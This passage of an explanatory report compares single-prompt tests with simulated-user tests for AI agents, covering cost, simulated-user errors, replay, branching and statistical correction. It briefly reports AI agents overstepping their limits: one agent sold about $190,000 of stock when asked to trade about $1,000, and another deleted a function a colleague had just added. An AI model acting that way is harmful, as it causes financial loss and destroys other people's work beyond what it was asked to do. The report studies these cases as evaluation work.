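At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues report, running GPT 5.5 once on every task costs about $209 with single prompts and $738 with the simulated user. For $738, a tester could run each single prompt three or four times, which would nearly halve the error from run-to-run variation.

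Cost is a weaker objection to simulated users in customer service. *UserProxyBench* puts the cost of the simulated user itself at between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation, depending on the model.

### Failures that belong to the user

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) shows that a poor simulated user can make a test badly understate an assistant's performance. With a basic simulated user, 137 of 500 workflows failed, a success rate of about 73%. With an improved one, only 34 failed. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so it rarely caused the failures. The basic user skipped steps, did them out of order or switched to a fallback too early.

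Annotators found errors by the simulated user in 40% of τ²-bench's shop conversations, 47% of its airline conversations and 16% of its telecom conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. The error rate can be much lower, as in τ-Knowledge (4 in 194), but someone has to read the conversations to measure it.

Simulated users' errors can also go unnoticed in runs that pass. In UserProxyBench, the simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. In one of these runs, a simulated phone customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

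Faults in a static test are in text and code that anyone can inspect and correct once, whereas a simulated user can make a new mistake in every run. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers corrected the errors and gave the model a less restrictive program to work in, it scored 95%.

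### Identical input, different output

An agent can behave differently each time it runs a static test, even though the prompts are the same. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, the simulated user speaks only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so first attempts should give the same results with and without the user. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one condition and failed in the other.

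To compare an agent's behavior exactly before and after a software change, a tester has to hold the model's output constant as well as the prompt. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a failed run. A developer can then run new code at chosen points and take everything else from the recording. In one of the paper's six cases, an agent asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay sends the same faulty order to the repaired tool and checks that a new limit blocks it.

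In all six cases, the test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. This shows only that the mechanism works, because Chawla and Koul wrote the cases, repairs and checks themselves and used a stand-in for the language model. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. Each recording tests only one input, and another 110 changes made no difference to the recorded case, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the check ignores, such as a status label.

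### Which test for which purpose

Fixed prompts are usually the better test for a known fault. Suppose an agent once refunded the wrong item, and its developers want to check after every update that it doesn't do so again. Anthropic calls this a regression test and expects a pass rate near 100%, so any failure is a warning. If a simulated user made 12% of tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would fail about 12 of 100 conversations. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite, built partly from past failures, that runs whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

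Strands Agents' *Simulate realistic users to evaluate multi-turn AI agents in Strands Evals* warns that loosely prompted simulated users drift between runs, which makes a real decline in the agent's performance hard to tell from chance. Databricks' *Conversation simulation*, by contrast, says an advantage of simulation is that testers can replay identical scenarios on new versions of an agent. Both claims can be right, because the scenario stays the same while the conversation changes.

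Single prompts also suit skills that don't depend on the user's replies. To test whether Claude searches the web at the right times, Anthropic used some questions that need a search, such as the weather, and others that don't, such as who founded Apple. A simulated user would only have added variation. But a single prompt tests only part of a conversational skill. It can show whether an agent asks for a missing order number, but not whether it uses the user's reply correctly.

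Single prompts are the better way to compare agents that will work alone from a full description. If the agents will talk to users, evaluators should run the same tasks with several user models, because a single-prompt ranking may not hold in conversation. Single prompts can still narrow the field cheaply. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 took the top two places under both methods. Sonnet 4.6 moved from last to third, though the gaps among the bottom three are within noise.

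Finding unknown failures requires users who respond to what the agent does, because nobody can write a prompt to test for a failure they haven't thought of. These users should vary and sometimes be difficult, and some should be real people rather than simulations. Someone then has to read the failed conversations to see whether the agent or the user caused each failure.

OpenAI has had some success using recorded conversations, rather than a responsive user, to predict how a model will do with people. In its *Deployment Simulation*, evaluators take recent conversations with an older model, remove its reply and have the new model write one instead. They count how often the new replies contain misbehaviour, then count again in real conversations after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports a test of these forecasts on GPT-5.4, limited to kinds of misbehaviour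 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI also reports accurate forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that outside researchers can use.

The real users' messages probably explain much of this success. The comparison was with challenging prompts, so it doesn't show whether recorded histories would beat simulated users. The method also tests only one reply to a history that an older model helped to write. Tool use is the hardest case, because the right reply depends on files, network services and earlier tool results. Simulated users checked against people are probably still the better choice for estimating an agent's success rate on whole tasks.

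### Fixed tasks with responsive users

Many tests combine the two methods by fixing the task and letting a simulated user carry on the conversation. *User Simulation*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes a test case with a fixed first message and a plan for the rest. The plan might be for the simulated user to ask the agent to roll a 20-sided die and then ask whether the result is prime.

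Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes a similar test, run on a frozen version of the agent and limited to five turns by default. Some tasks need more. In SWE-INTERACT, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged about seven exchanges even with the simulated user that kept conversations shorter.

ADK's documentation shows what developers can do now, but not how reliable the results are. ADK's default measures need an expected reply, which a conversation with a simulated user doesn't have, so its example checks for made-up claims and unsafe content instead. An agent could pass both checks without doing the task. Even with a good way to verify that the task was done, a test with simulated users can't show how much of the difference between two agents comes from the different messages they received.

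### Saving a failure as a fixed test

When a simulated conversation goes wrong, a tester can save the part before the mistake as a recorded history. For Yusuf Rossi's case from τ-bench, the history would end where he agrees to the new keyboard. The agent would pass if it asked whether he had anything else to exchange before calling the exchange tool.

*Agent Testing*, part of ElevenLabs' documentation for its voice agents, describes how a developer can turn a real conversation that went badly into a test. The software copies the conversation, and the developer describes what the agent should have done. A simulated user can also continue a partial conversation to test whether the agent recovers.

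Before saving a failed conversation as a fixed test, the tester should check that the agent caused the failure, since the mistake may have been the simulated user's. Even a sound test shows only that the agent avoids one mistake at one point in one conversation. A new version of the agent might never reach that point, or might make the same mistake when the wording is slightly different.

### Branches from a shared point

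A tester can also save a run partway through, with its files and databases, and continue it in several ways. This saves money as well. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run requires rerunning only the steps from that point on.

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses branches to isolate the effect of a change midway through a coding task. One branch continues undisturbed, while in the other, for example, a colleague edits the code or the user revises the goal. GPT-6 Astra completed 67.4% of the undisturbed branches, the highest rate among 17 agents, but 24.8% of the disturbed ones. Because both branches start from the same state, earlier differences between runs can't explain the drop.

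But stricter checks may explain some of it. In one Django task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a function that a colleague had just added. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the function was missing. In two of the 12 kinds of change, no agent had a paired success. Anthropic advises that a zero pass rate over many attempts usually points to a broken task, so those two are worth rechecking. Each agent takes its own route to the branching point, so SWE-Shift is better for comparing an agent with itself than with other agents.

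In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) look for failures by branching from finished τ-bench conversations. A language model reads a conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would most change what the agent does. It writes three alternatives, and the test continues from that point with the one least like the original. The table gives averages over three domains, with 12 runs per task.

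| Runs | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 complete runs, 4 branches with the ordinary simulated user | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a deliberately different reply | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone found failures more efficiently but in fewer tasks, presumably because the branches share their beginnings with earlier runs. Adding the new replies made up for this, though three extra tasks is a small gain. A language-model judge rated about 25% of the new messages as missing the user's intent, compared with 28% of the ordinary ones, so the simulated user may have caused some of the failures. Because the method picks the points where agents are likely to change course, its failure rate doesn't measure how often real customers would see a failure.

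### Many simulated runs, fewer human ones

Simulated users can cover thousands of tasks, and people can do a random sample of them to correct the result. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human results with a large set of predictions. Let $f_i$ be the agent's result on task $i$ with a simulated user and $y_i$ its result with a person. With $N$ simulated tasks and a sample of $n$ that people also did, the estimated success rate with people is

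$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 72% of 2,000 simulated tasks. On a sample of 100, it succeeds on 70% with simulated users and 58% with people. Subtracting that 12-point difference from 72% gives an estimated success rate of 60% with people.

Whether this beats using the human results alone depends on how well the two sets of results agree task by task. If both have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of the estimate is about

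$$\frac{2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for people alone. The simulation therefore helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. At 0.8, it makes the interval about 37% narrower. Single pass-or-fail runs will seldom agree that closely, because the agent's own behaviour varies from run to run. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the predictions get.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) applies the idea to coding agents, combining feedback from real users with a model's predictions to estimate the effect of a change to the agent. The correction holds only for the agents and kinds of task that people have tried. A new agent may do better with simulated users but no better with people, so it needs its own runs with people. If the participants are only playing customers, as they were for Zhou and colleagues, the estimate also reflects any difference between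 their behavior and that of real customers.
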